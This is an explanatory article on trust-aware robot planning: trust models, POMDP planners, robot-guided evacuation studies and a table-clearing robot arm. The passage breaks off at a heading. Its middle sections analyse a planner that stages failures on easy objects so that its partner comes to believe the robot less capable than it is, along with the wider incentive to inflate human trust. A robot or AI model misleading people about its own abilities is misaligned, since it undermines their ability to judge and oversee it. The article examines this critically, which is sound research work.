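# Trust-aware robot planning and the incentive to inflate human trust

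## What trust in a robot is and how it changes

Trust-aware robot planning is a set of methods in human-robot interaction. The robot continually estimates how much its human partner trusts it, predicts how its actions will change that trust, and uses both when deciding what to do. A drone that reports threats or a car that drives itself depends on a person letting it work, so a planner that ignores trust may choose an action that seems best but that the person stops halfway through.

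Once a robot can influence people's trust, though, raising that trust may increase the planner's reward whether or not the robot is trustworthy. When this happens depends on what trust is, how experience changes it, and how it affects what people do.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Much of the field uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Both conditions are necessary, because somebody who has already watched the robot finish the job doesn't need to trust it, and neither does somebody who loses nothing if it fails. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) adopts Lee and See's definition for its work on drones.

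Trust is a person's attitude toward the robot. Reliance is what the person does because of that attitude, such as not intervening, not monitoring, or following the robot's advice. Reliability is the robot's actual probability of success on a given task. These three do not always match. For example, a nurse might trust a delivery robot and still check every tray because the hospital requires it.

Researchers call relying on a machine too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse, terms that go back to 1997 work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse reduces safety because nobody is watching when the machine fails, while disuse reduces efficiency because a person does work the machine could do.

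Trust is calibrated when the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success matches its reliability on that task. It is inflated when the estimate is higher than the reliability, and a robot inflates trust when it acts to produce that gap. The level of trust and its calibration are different quantities. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a simulation, without human participants, in which the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score, 73.2, although only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The scenario with the lowest trust, 38.2, had the highest productivity.

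Trust that exceeds the robot's reliability is also different from trust that exceeds the evidence the person has seen. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding in five attempts out of five. A person who began with no opinion and saw that run could reasonably put the robot's chance of success at six in seven, or 86%. Their trust would be inflated even though their reasoning was sound. A new user who has never seen a robot work may instead guess from its looks that it succeeds 95% of the time. If that guess is right, the user's trust isn't inflated, although they had no evidence of its performance.

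The distinction matters because a robot's reliability varies by task. A robot that shows a person only easy tasks gives them accurate evidence of its reliability on those tasks. If the person assumes it is equally reliable on a hard task, their trust is inflated for that task, even though every success they saw was real.

### Planning when trust is hidden

A robot cannot observe trust directly. It sees only what people do, and they sometimes intervene despite high trust or hold back despite low trust. The standard mathematical tool for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means the current state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and "partially observable" means the planner cannot see all of it.

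In an invented example, a self-driving car is behind a slow truck and can either overtake or stay behind. The hidden state is the driver's trust, which is either high or low. If the car starts to overtake, a high-trust driver lets it finish 90% of the time and a low-trust driver 40% of the time; otherwise the driver grabs the wheel. The observation is whether the driver grabs the wheel. The reward is 10 for a finished overtake, −10 for an interrupted one, and 2 for staying behind.

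The car's belief is the probability it assigns to high trust. Say the belief is 0.35. If the driver lets the car finish, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

(0.35 × 0.9) / (0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.4) ≈ 0.55.

If the driver grabs the wheel, the belief drops to about 0.08.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. When only one decision is left, overtaking at belief *b* gives an average reward of 10*b* − 2, while staying behind gives a safe reward of 2. The best policy is therefore to overtake only if *b* is above 0.4, so at 0.35 the car should stay behind.

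With two trucks to pass, overtaking the first one becomes the better choice. Planners usually discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, staying behind twice is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Overtaking earns only 1.5 on average at the first truck, but it gives the car information about the driver that it can use at the second, which brings the total to about 4.07. If a finished overtake also turns a low-trust driver into a high-trust driver 30% of the time, the total rises to about 4.77.

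The first overtake gains about 0.27 in value from what the car learns and, if trust can change, about another 0.70 from its effect on the driver's trust. The calculation does not include whether the driver's new opinion of the car is accurate.

Published planners have the same parts, with more states and longer horizons. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, define theirs by its states, robot actions, observations, a transition function for how states change, an observation function, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a starting belief. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of γ^*k* *r_k*, where *r_k* is the reward at step *k*. A trust-POMDP is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the human's trust.

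A designer needs two models of people to build a trust-aware planner. The trust dynamics model describes how trust changes after the robot succeeds, fails or is interrupted, such as the 30% chance of gaining the driver's trust in the car example. The trust-behavior model describes how the human acts at each level of trust, such as the 90% and 40% figures in that example. An error in either model can lead the planner to a poor policy, and researchers have to learn both from people whose trust they can only measure indirectly.

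### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. A questionnaire by the psychologist Bonnie Muir, from early research on automation, has four questions. They cover how predictable the machine's behavior is from moment to moment, how far the person can count on it to do its job, how much faith the person has that it will cope with similar situations in the future, and how much the person trusts it overall. Only the second is close to an estimate of reliability. The question about faith concerns situations the person hasn't observed, so trust is most likely to differ from the evidence there.

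Many experiments have measured trust only once, at the end. Guo and Yang call this a "snapshot" view and point out that two people can report the same trust at one moment after very different histories. In the dataset they use, participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The participants also rated the drones' reliability separately, which is sensible because a person may think a drone is right 80% of the time and still not feel comfortable depending on it. A trust score of 0.8 therefore does not necessarily mean an estimated success rate of 80%, and comparing trust scores with reliability gives only a rough test of calibration.

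Constantly asking people how much they trust a robot interrupts their work. The alternative is to infer trust from behavior, such as how often people step in or whether they follow the robot's directions. This is easier and less intrusive, but it measures reliance rather than trust.

### A model of trust built from experience

Guo and Yang's trust dynamics model is simple enough to work through by hand. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Here α stands for accumulated good experience and β for accumulated bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

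trust = α / (α + β).

α grows by a fixed weight *w^s* after each success, and β grows by a fixed weight *w^f* after each failure. The starting values of α and β and the two weights differ from person to person, and the model learns them from trust reports.

In a later simulation, Guo and colleagues set the weights to 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, to reflect the finding that failures usually move trust more. One of their starting points was α = 100 and β = 50, so trust begins at 100/150, or 0.67. One failure raises β to 70, and trust falls to 100/170, or 0.59. Trust then takes four successes to recover, rising to 0.61, 0.63, 0.65 and 140/210, or 0.67.

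The number of successes needed to undo a failure depends on where trust started. To restore trust, α has to grow in the same proportion as β just did, which takes (*w^f* / *w^s*) × (α / β) successes. With these weights, a person whose trust started at 0.5 needs two successes to recover, and a person who started at 0.9 needs eighteen. The amount of past experience doesn't change this number, but more experience makes the fall smaller. Starting from (1000, 500), the same failure lowers trust only from 0.67 to 0.66.

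When trust is low, a success can change it more than a failure in this model, even though failures have double the weight, because trust has less room to fall. At (50, 100), where trust is 0.33, a success adds about 0.042 and a failure removes about 0.039.

Over a long series of tasks, trust settles down. If the robot's reliability is a constant *r*, Guo and Yang show that trust approaches

*r w^s* / (*r w^s* + (1 − *r*) *w^f*).

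With weights of 10 and 20 this reduces to *r* / (2 − *r*). Trust ends up at 0.54 for a robot with a reliability of 0.7, at 0.67 for a reliability of 0.8, and at 0.82 for a reliability of 0.9. If trust is read as an estimate of the robot's success rate, a person who weighs failures more heavily and sees every outcome on the same kind of task ends up somewhat too sceptical. Such a person may still end up with inflated trust if they start with too high an opinion and see too few outcomes to correct it, miss some of the failures, or see mostly tasks that are easy for the robot. A planner can influence the last two conditions, because it chooses what the robot does in front of the person.

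Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones while steering them with a joystick. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. To predict each person's trust, the researchers fitted the model's general assumptions to data from the other 38 people, then tuned it on that person's first ten trials. After that, they gave the model a new trust report from the person every ten trials. Its predictions typically differed from the person's reported trust by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

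The comparison slightly favors the new model, because the weaker competitor normally also uses the person's interventions as evidence. Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models used only the robot's performance. The results still support the model's general form. Most people's trust fluctuated early and then steadied, and for most people the fitted weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes.

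Other rules are possible. For example, a planner for clearing a table with a human partner uses a linear rule learned from data. The Beta model leaves out anything the robot might say, so an apology after a failure has no effect in it, although apologies can restore some trust in experiments. It also treats the robot's reliability as fixed, so it can't describe a robot that learns as it works.

### How people differ

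Trust changes differently from person to person, which an average curve doesn't show. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. Most were what they called Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed performance and then stabilized. Some were oscillators, whose trust kept swinging. The other four were disbelievers, who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

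Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, looked for types in a different task. They had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots that searched a 50 km by 50 km region for 30 survivors. The supervisor could spread the group out to search faster or draw it together to detect survivors more reliably. Participants filled in a 14-question trust scale before each session. During the session, they reported changes in trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds.

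The researchers then fitted each person's trust with two linear equations, one for moments when the robots were finding survivors faster than their longer-run record would suggest and one for moments when they were slower. Three groups came out:

| Group | Share of participants | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Trust rises and falls at roughly similar rates |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Trust is quick to lose and slow to gain |
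| Optimistic | 8.2% | Trust is quick to gain and slow to lose |

If these shares hold more widely, a planner that assumes everyone loses a lot of trust after a failure is wrong about most people. The optimistic group's trust would be the easiest to inflate, because it rises quickly after a run of successes and falls little after a run of failures.

I would not lean on the exact shares, however.

Williams and colleagues used three groups because a larger number produced groups with only one person. They sorted people by how their trust carried over from one moment to the next and left out how strongly it responded to performance. In the pessimistic group, the fitted response to performance is negative, which taken literally means that good results slightly lowered trust. So the labels describe how a person's trust drifts better than how it reacts to any single success or failure.

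The same person may respond differently from one session to the next. When Williams and colleagues used each person's first session to predict the second, the worst errors of the individual models were larger than those of the pessimistic and optimistic group models. They attribute this to models being tailored to first-session behavior that some people did not repeat.

### Following a robot that has just failed

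In all of these models, a failure lowers trust, and lower trust should reduce reliance. The best-known evidence against this link between trust and reliance comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room and then staged a fire. All 26 followed the robot during the emergency, including the half who had just watched it guide them badly.

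In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. In the version where it guided people badly, it led them into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. Participants then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs.

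The whole project involved 42 volunteers, including some in smaller exploratory variations. In one variation, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told people it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter.

The result is striking, but it measures reliance. Following a robot down a hallway doesn't show how likely a person thought it was to succeed, and the back exit was a real exit. The sample is also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow the robot after a failure, the true rate of following could still be as low as about 80%.

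Some explanations don't require anyone to have overestimated the robot's reliability. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 paper, suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand over responsibility. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' own worry that participants kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it make mistakes in a related task. Only this last explanation is clearly about inflated trust.

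Experiments on screens had pointed the other way. Robinette (2015) reported a significant loss of trust after a single robot failure in a navigation task. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a later virtual experiment with remote participants, which varied whether the robot had made a mistake and whether a crowd was running in the opposite direction. It also compared a robot that led people all the way with a series of robots that each pointed the way to the next. These are the shares of people who followed:

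| What the participant had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots point the way in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the robot reduced how often people followed it in this study, by 15 percentage points in the simplest comparison, but the crowd and the style of guidance mattered more. Part of the apparent trust in the 2016 study may therefore have come from the situation, in which participants stood in smoke with a robot close by and no crowd heading the other way.

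Later work with physical robots confirms that people readily follow them. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) exposed 112 unsuspecting people to a smoke alarm and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Of these, 95.28% followed the robot, but that figure pools all conditions and so does not isolate the effect of an earlier failure.

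Immersion may matter more than physical risk in explaining why on-screen experiments and physical evacuations give different results. A preregistered virtual-reality study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, recreated a physical robot evacuation and found close matches in which exit people chose, how long they took and how much they trusted the robot. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) designed a closer test of the original finding. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a fire or a shooting begins, and participants learn beforehand that they may use any exit. The paper, published before the results, predicts that people will still tend to follow the robot.

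The link from trust to behavior is hard for a planner to model. Guo and colleagues' simulation sets the probability that a person follows the robot's advice equal to the person's trust. At a trust of 0.59, the level after one failure in the worked example, the chance that all 13 people would follow is about one in a thousand. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured those 13 people's trust on that scale. But a trust-behavior model learned in a calm task could badly underestimate how many people will follow a faulty robot through smoke.

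## A planner that treats trust as a hidden state

One of the most fully described trust-aware planners controls a robot arm that clears a table with a human partner. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built it after seeing that people new to the robot often stopped it from moving a wine glass, although it could handle every object on the table. Their planner, described in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, is a trust-POMDP in which the robot mainly chooses which object to pick up next.

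The first paper covered only a robot that never fails. An extended paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), added failures and found a plan in which the robot fails at easy objects on purpose to lower its partner's trust. *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published a revised version in 2020.

### The table-clearing task

The table holds three sealed plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot reaches for one of the remaining objects. The human sees which one and either lets the robot continue or steps in and moves the object. Human and robot share one reward:

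| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Human intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success always earns a higher reward than an intervention because it saves the human effort. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the human can pick it up, but dropping a can or a glass does, because the can spills and the glass breaks. Participants saw these rewards before they started.

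The rewards determine how confident a person should be before letting the robot continue. If the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability *q*, letting it try the glass is worth 3*q* − 9(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 3/4. For the can, *q* has to be above 2/3. For a bottle there is no minimum, because the worst outcome is 0, so even someone who doubts the robot can let it take the bottles at no risk.

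### How trust enters the plan

The state consists of the condition of the table, which the robot can observe, and the human's trust, *θ*, a hidden whole number from 1 to 7.

A person's next choice could depend on everything that has happened so far, but the number of possible histories grows too quickly to plan over. So Chen and colleagues assume that trust summarizes the history well enough. In their model, two people with the same trust and the same table in front of them are equally likely to intervene, whatever happened earlier.

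The trust dynamics model is a straight line with noise around it:

*θ*(next) ~ Normal(*α* *θ* + *β*, *σ*²).

The values of *α*, *β* and *σ* depend on which object the robot reached for and on whether it succeeded, failed or was interrupted. Three objects and three outcomes give nine versions of the rule. In an invented example, *α* is 0.8, *β* is 1.4 and *σ* is 0.5 after a success with the can. A person at trust 3 then moves to 3.8 on average, and a person at trust 6 moves to 6.2. The planner uses whole-number trust levels, so it takes the height of the bell curve at each level from 1 to 7 and rescales the heights to sum to 1. The person at trust 3 then has a 22% chance of staying at 3, 73% of rising to 4 and 4% of reaching 5.

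Unlike the Beta model of Guo and Yang, this rule doesn't record how much experience a person has. A failure affects someone at trust 5 the same way whether they have watched the robot once or a thousand times.

The trust-behavior model has two stages. Trust first determines the person's estimate that the robot will succeed with a particular object:

*q* = S(*cθ* + *d*), where S(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*).

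S is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constants *c* and *d* differ for each object, so the same level of trust can go with a high estimate for bottles and a low one for the glass. The second stage turns that estimate into a choice:

P(human lets the robot continue) = S(*q* × reward for success + (1 − *q*) × reward for failure).

The expression inside the second S is the average reward for letting the robot continue. Intervening is worth 0, so the person is more likely than not to let the robot continue whenever that average is positive, but they don't always pick the better option. Putting the task's rewards into this formula gives the following chances that the person lets the robot continue:

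| Person's estimate of success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The person's estimate has a large effect on whether they intervene for the glass but little effect for a bottle. Oddly, the formula implies that someone who is certain the robot can move a bottle still intervenes 27% of the time, because the model treats the choice as close to random when little is at stake.

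### Inferring trust from interventions

The robot's belief is a list of seven probabilities, one for each level of trust. After each step the planner applies Bayes' rule to what the human just did, as in the car example, and then uses the trust dynamics model to shift the probabilities toward higher or lower trust according to the outcome.

Suppose the human is equally likely to be at trust 3, with an estimate of 0.6 for every object, or at trust 6, with an estimate of 0.9. The robot reaches for the can. If the human lets it continue, the probability of trust 6 rises from 50% to 67%. If the human intervenes, it falls to 25%. Reaching for a bottle would have given the robot almost no information, since the probability would rise only to 52% if the human let the robot continue. Reaching for the glass would be the most informative, raising the probability to 86% if the human didn't intervene,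 but dropping the glass also carries the largest penalty.

A POMDP is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm called SARSOP, which computes a plan in advance and reduces the computation by focusing on beliefs the robot could reach while acting well. The plan gives an action for every belief and every state of the table. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward at the last step counts almost as much as one at the first.

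In the journal version, Chen and colleagues estimate that SARSOP can handle about nine objects on the table, because each added object quadruples the number of states. For larger problems, they suggest algorithms that search ahead only from the robot's current belief, such as one used to drive a car through a crowd, replanning three times a second.

### Learning the model from people

Chen and colleagues learned both models from data they collected on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They recruited 231 people and kept data from 222. Each participant watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, watched the outcome and then answered Muir's four trust questions again. The participant's trust score was the average of the four answers. The robot always succeeded in one session of data collection and failed with high probability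 in the other.

Trust rose after successes, especially when it was low, and fell after failures, especially when it was high. After an intervention, it stayed level or dropped slightly. A capable robot can therefore remain distrusted if a person keeps intervening, because that person never sees it succeed.

The evidence that trust helps to predict interventions is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. Chen and colleagues compared their trust-behavior model with one in which each person's estimate of the robot never changes. They scored both by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the choices people made. Values closer to zero are better. The model with trust scored −153.37, and the model without it scored −156.40.

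Chen and colleagues reported the same two numbers in the first paper, which used data from 76 people and a robot that never failed. The comparison therefore almost certainly describes those 76 people, not all 222.

The improvement is also small. If the scores cover all five choices by each of the 76 people, adding trust raises the typical probability the model gives a person's actual choice from about 66.3% to 66.8%. The model with trust also has at least three more constants to adjust, and extra constants nearly always improve the fit. The two models score about the same on the Akaike criterion, a common measure that penalizes each added constant. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores of both models to large differences between people. The planner uses one average model for everybody, although people's trust changes in quite different ways.

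### Tests with a robot that always succeeded

Chen and colleagues then tested the planner against a "myopic" robot, which used the model without trust and went for the largest reward first. It reached for the glass, then the can, then the three bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the three bottles, then reached for the can and finally the glass. Both robots succeeded whenever participants let them continue, but participants didn't know beforehand that they would. Participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but the planner didn't use their answers.

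| | Online, with videos | In person, with a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 (101 trust-POMDP, 100 myopic) | 20 (10 in each group) |
| Difference in total reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Fewer interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The trust-POMDP robot earned more reward in both experiments. F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Chen and colleagues think the effect was larger in person because some online participants weren't paying full attention and because a video is less convincing than a real robot arm. Both explanations are plausible, but an effect size from ten people per group is very imprecise.

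Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups. It rose in both as people watched the robot succeed. The trust-POMDP robot did better because it reached for the glass after trust had risen, while the myopic robot reached for it when trust was at its lowest.

In the trust-behavior model, the order can matter a lot. For example, a person's estimate for every object might be 0.6 at the start and 0.9 by the last step. If the robot reaches for the glass first, the person lets it continue 14% of the time, which earns 0.43 points on average. If it reaches for the glass last, the person lets it continue 86% of the time, which earns 2.57. Moving a bottle from last place to first lowers the average by only about 0.07 points.

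Chen and colleagues give a second reason why the trust curves looked alike. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, most clearly for the can and the glass in the real-robot experiment. People interrupted the myopic robot more at the start, but when they let it move the glass or the can, its success raised their trust more. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues refitted the trust dynamics model with separate rules for the first two steps and the last three. The new plan moves the can up to second in the order, when a success still raises trust more. They computed this plan from the data of the 20 people in the real-robot experiment and report no further experiment with it.

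These experiments show that taking the easy objects first beats taking the most valuable ones first. A robot with no model of trust that always moved the bottles, then the can, then the glass would have followed the same order as the trust-POMDP robot, but neither experiment included one. The experiments also don't distinguish a planner that maximizes reward from one that maximizes trust. Chen and colleagues note that the two behave similarly on this task, and they found a difference in reward only by simulating 10,000 runs.

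The experiments also can't show inflated trust. The robot was 100% reliable on every object, so nobody could overestimate it, and each increase in trust made people's estimates more accurate.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues next considered a robot that breaks the glass nine times out of ten. If the human lets it try, the average reward is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the team does much better if the human intervenes. With this change alone, the planner has the robot reach for the glass first. Trust is relatively low at the start, so that is when the human is most likely to stop the robot.

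They then gave the robot the option of failing deliberately at any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The best plan now starts with the can, which tests how much the human trusts the robot. What follows depends on the human's response:

- If the human intervenes, trust is probably low already, and the robot goes on to the glass without staging any failures.
- If the human lets the robot take the can, trust is probably high. The robot then fails at the bottles on purpose and reaches for the glass last, when the human has become likely to stop it.

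One passage in the journal version mistakenly reverses these two branches, but the rest of the paper and the logic of the plan support this order.

With the lower reward for bottles, the robot gives up at most 0.9 points by deliberately failing at all three. Failing on purpose earns more on average than clearing the bottles and then reaching for the glass if it makes the human about 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot try the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the robot would give up as many as 3 points, and that likelihood would have to fall by about 38 percentage points. So the behavior depends on having both easy tasks that earn very little and one hard task with a large penalty for failure.

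Chen and colleagues compared this plan with one that maximizes trust instead of reward. The trust-maximizing robot starts with the glass, but for a different reason. If the human stops the robot, they don't see it fail; otherwise, the failure comes early, when there is less trust to lose.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the reward-maximizing plan scored −1.36 on average and the trust-maximizing plan scored −1.65. Chen and colleagues give −1.33 and −1.67 in the journal version, with a small effect size of 0.1. The difference is statistically significant mainly because there were so many runs.

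No human participant worked with a robot that followed this plan. The extended paper's abstract could suggest otherwise, because it mentions the deliberate failures directly after the two experiments with people. The data from people show that failures lower trust in this task, but not that a sequence of staged failures would lead a trusting person to rescue the glass.

The simulated people also behaved according to the same model that the planner used. By definition, the plan that maximizes reward in a model earns at least as much in that model as any other plan, so its higher score was guaranteed, apart from chance and rounding. The simulation does show that the best plan for reward and the best plan for trust can differ, and by how much. Chen and colleagues give no score for a reward-maximizing robot that isn't allowed to fail on purpose, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes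 from the staged failures.

### Whether the planner calibrates trust

Chen and colleagues conclude that their planner "calibrates human trust to match it to the robot's manipulation capabilities". The robot builds trust with easy objects when trust is too low and reduces it by failing when trust is too high.

The first half of this claim fits the experiments, in which people at first doubted a robot that never failed. The second half is true for the glass but not for the bottles.

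The robot's reliability with the glass is 10%, so a person whose estimate falls from 90% to 50% still trusts it too much with the glass. At 50%, the trust-behavior model already predicts that the person will intervene about 95% of the time, and lowering the estimate to 10% would add less than 0.4 points to the reward. The planner lowers trust to change what the person does, and most of that change happens well before the person's estimate is accurate.

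The staged failures with the bottles move the person's estimate of the robot's ability away from the truth. If the robot can in fact move a bottle every time it tries, someone who began with no opinion and watched it fail in all three attempts could still reasonably put its chance of success at one in five. They would reach a false belief through sound reasoning, because the robot chose the outcomes they saw.

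A person who expects this robot to fail at the next bottle is right as long as the robot is still following the plan. But people also use their opinion of a robot to decide what to give it later, and for that they need to know what it can do when it tries to succeed. The planner's reward stops when the table is clear, so it doesn't penalize the robot if its partner takes over the bottles at the next meal.

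The problem comes from treating trust as a single number. In the trust-behavior model, lower trust reduces the person's estimates for the bottle, the can and the glass together, and the robot has no action that corrects only the estimate for the glass. Even an accurate overall opinion wouldn't help. A robot that always succeeds with the bottles and the can but succeeds with the glass one time in ten averages 82% across the five objects. A person who applied that figure to the glass would let the robot try, because 82% is above the 75% threshold.

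Chen and colleagues list representing trust as a single number among their limitations, and three of them worked on a study that tested this simplification. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a robot doing household tasks and, separately, a simulated self-driving car. Each participant rated their trust in the robot on several tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at related ones, and rated it again. After the demonstrations, trust in an untested household task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale when the tasks were of the same kind, and by 1.78 points when they were not. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust is "more than a simple scalar quantity".

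They also found that success carries over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving tasks, the difference in trust was 1.25 points when the new task was easier than the demonstrated one and 2.43 when it was harder. A robot that succeeds with the bottles may therefore gain less trust with the glass than one would predict from a single number for trust. Failures seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, although that result was not statistically significant. If it holds, a staged failure with a bottle would make people doubt the robot with the glass, as the plan requires.

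### What a staged failure does to people's estimates

Later research gives some idea of how strongly people would react if the robot failed with a bottle. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (complete confidence in the coin) to +5 (complete confidence in the robot).

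A person controlled the arm remotely without telling participants, so all the failures were staged, as they would be in Chen and colleagues' plan. The average score fell by 3.40 points when the arm pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.46 when it froze. The score hardly changed when the arm smoothly put a thermos, instead of the bottle, in the trash, and 42% of those who saw this counted it as a success. After the researchers corrected for running several tests, the evidence that the type of failure matters was weak, but it suggests that a robot trying to lower trust would have to look clumsy and not just confused.

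The damage had mostly faded after two more videos in which the robot succeeded. By then, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, although the average score was still lower for people who had first seen only a failure (3.88) than for everyone else (4.58). A false belief about bottles might therefore be easy to correct if the person gives the robot another chance and the robot stops failing on purpose.

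Failing on purpose could do more harm if people realized that the robot was doing it. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, so that trust depends only on how capable the robot seems. But *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) found that people's decisions to hand over a task depend on both what they think the robot can do and what they think it intends. In Violette and colleagues' study, some people who saw the arm put a marker in a mug instead of moving the bottle thought it was disobeying. The trust-POMDP has no variable for this kind of suspicion, so in the model a staged failure has the same effect as a real one.

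### Asking for help instead

The simplest solution would be for the robot to leave the glass to the human. Chen and colleagues' robot can't do this, because it has to reach for something at every step. Under their reward scheme, a person who cleared the whole table alone would score 0, which is better than the planner's −1.36. A robot that moved the can and the bottles but left the glass to the human would usually score more than 0 and would not have to mislead anyone.

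Chen and colleagues use failures because their arm can't speak. They also doubt that words would be enough, citing Tesla drivers, who are told to keep their hands on the wheel but may ignore the warning after thousands of miles without trouble. This worry is reasonable for general warnings, but a robot that hands over one particular object doesn't depend on the person remembering a warning.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tests a planner that can ask for help. In the simulation, a robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches and can interrupt it. The robot succeeds 97% of the time without obstacles and 75% of the time with them. The team gets 3 points for a success, 1 if the robot asks the person to do the job by remote control, 0 if the person interrupts and −4 for a failure.

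Their model has two levels of trust, high and low, and they fitted it to the behavior of 33 people. A failure on an easy object turned high trust into low trust with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a hard object. Success on a hard object restored trust with a probability of 0.64, while success on an easy one never did. By these estimates, failing to move a bottle would be an effective way to lower trust, and moving more bottles would not restore it. Some of the estimates are rough, with an uncertainty of 0.19 for the effect of an easy failure and 0.27 for a hard success. Violette and colleagues found that trust recovered quickly, but they measured bets on one repeated task, while Mangalindan and colleagues inferred a general level of trust from interruptions.

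Under the best plan, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. It asks for help with hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. Eighteen people worked with both this planner and one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware planner and 69 with the other.

Most of that gain probably comes from predicting interruptions, not from changing trust. A hard attempt that the person allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and asking is worth 1, so attempting is better if the person will allow it at least 80% of the time. People with high trust allowed it 94% of the time, and people with low trust 43% of the time. The overall chance of being allowed therefore reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is about 0.73, which is also the planner's threshold. A robot that looked only one step ahead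 would switch from asking to attempting at the same point.

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help on hard objects also repairs trust, but their estimate of that effect is a probability of 0.13 with an uncertainty of 0.17, so it could easily be zero. Participants reported more trust after working with the trust-aware planner, scoring an average of 50.7 compared with 44.9 after the other planner. The questionnaire didn't measure how often they expected the robot to succeed with each kind of object, so the increase could have made their trust either more accurate or less accurate.

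## When a shared payoff rewards inflated trust

The table-clearing robot can have a reason to mislead its partner, even though they share one reward and both lose if the glass breaks. The reward depends on what the person does and how the robot performs, not on whether the person's opinion of the robot is accurate. When people make poor use of accurate opinions, a false opinion can earn the team more.

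### The payoff from a false estimate

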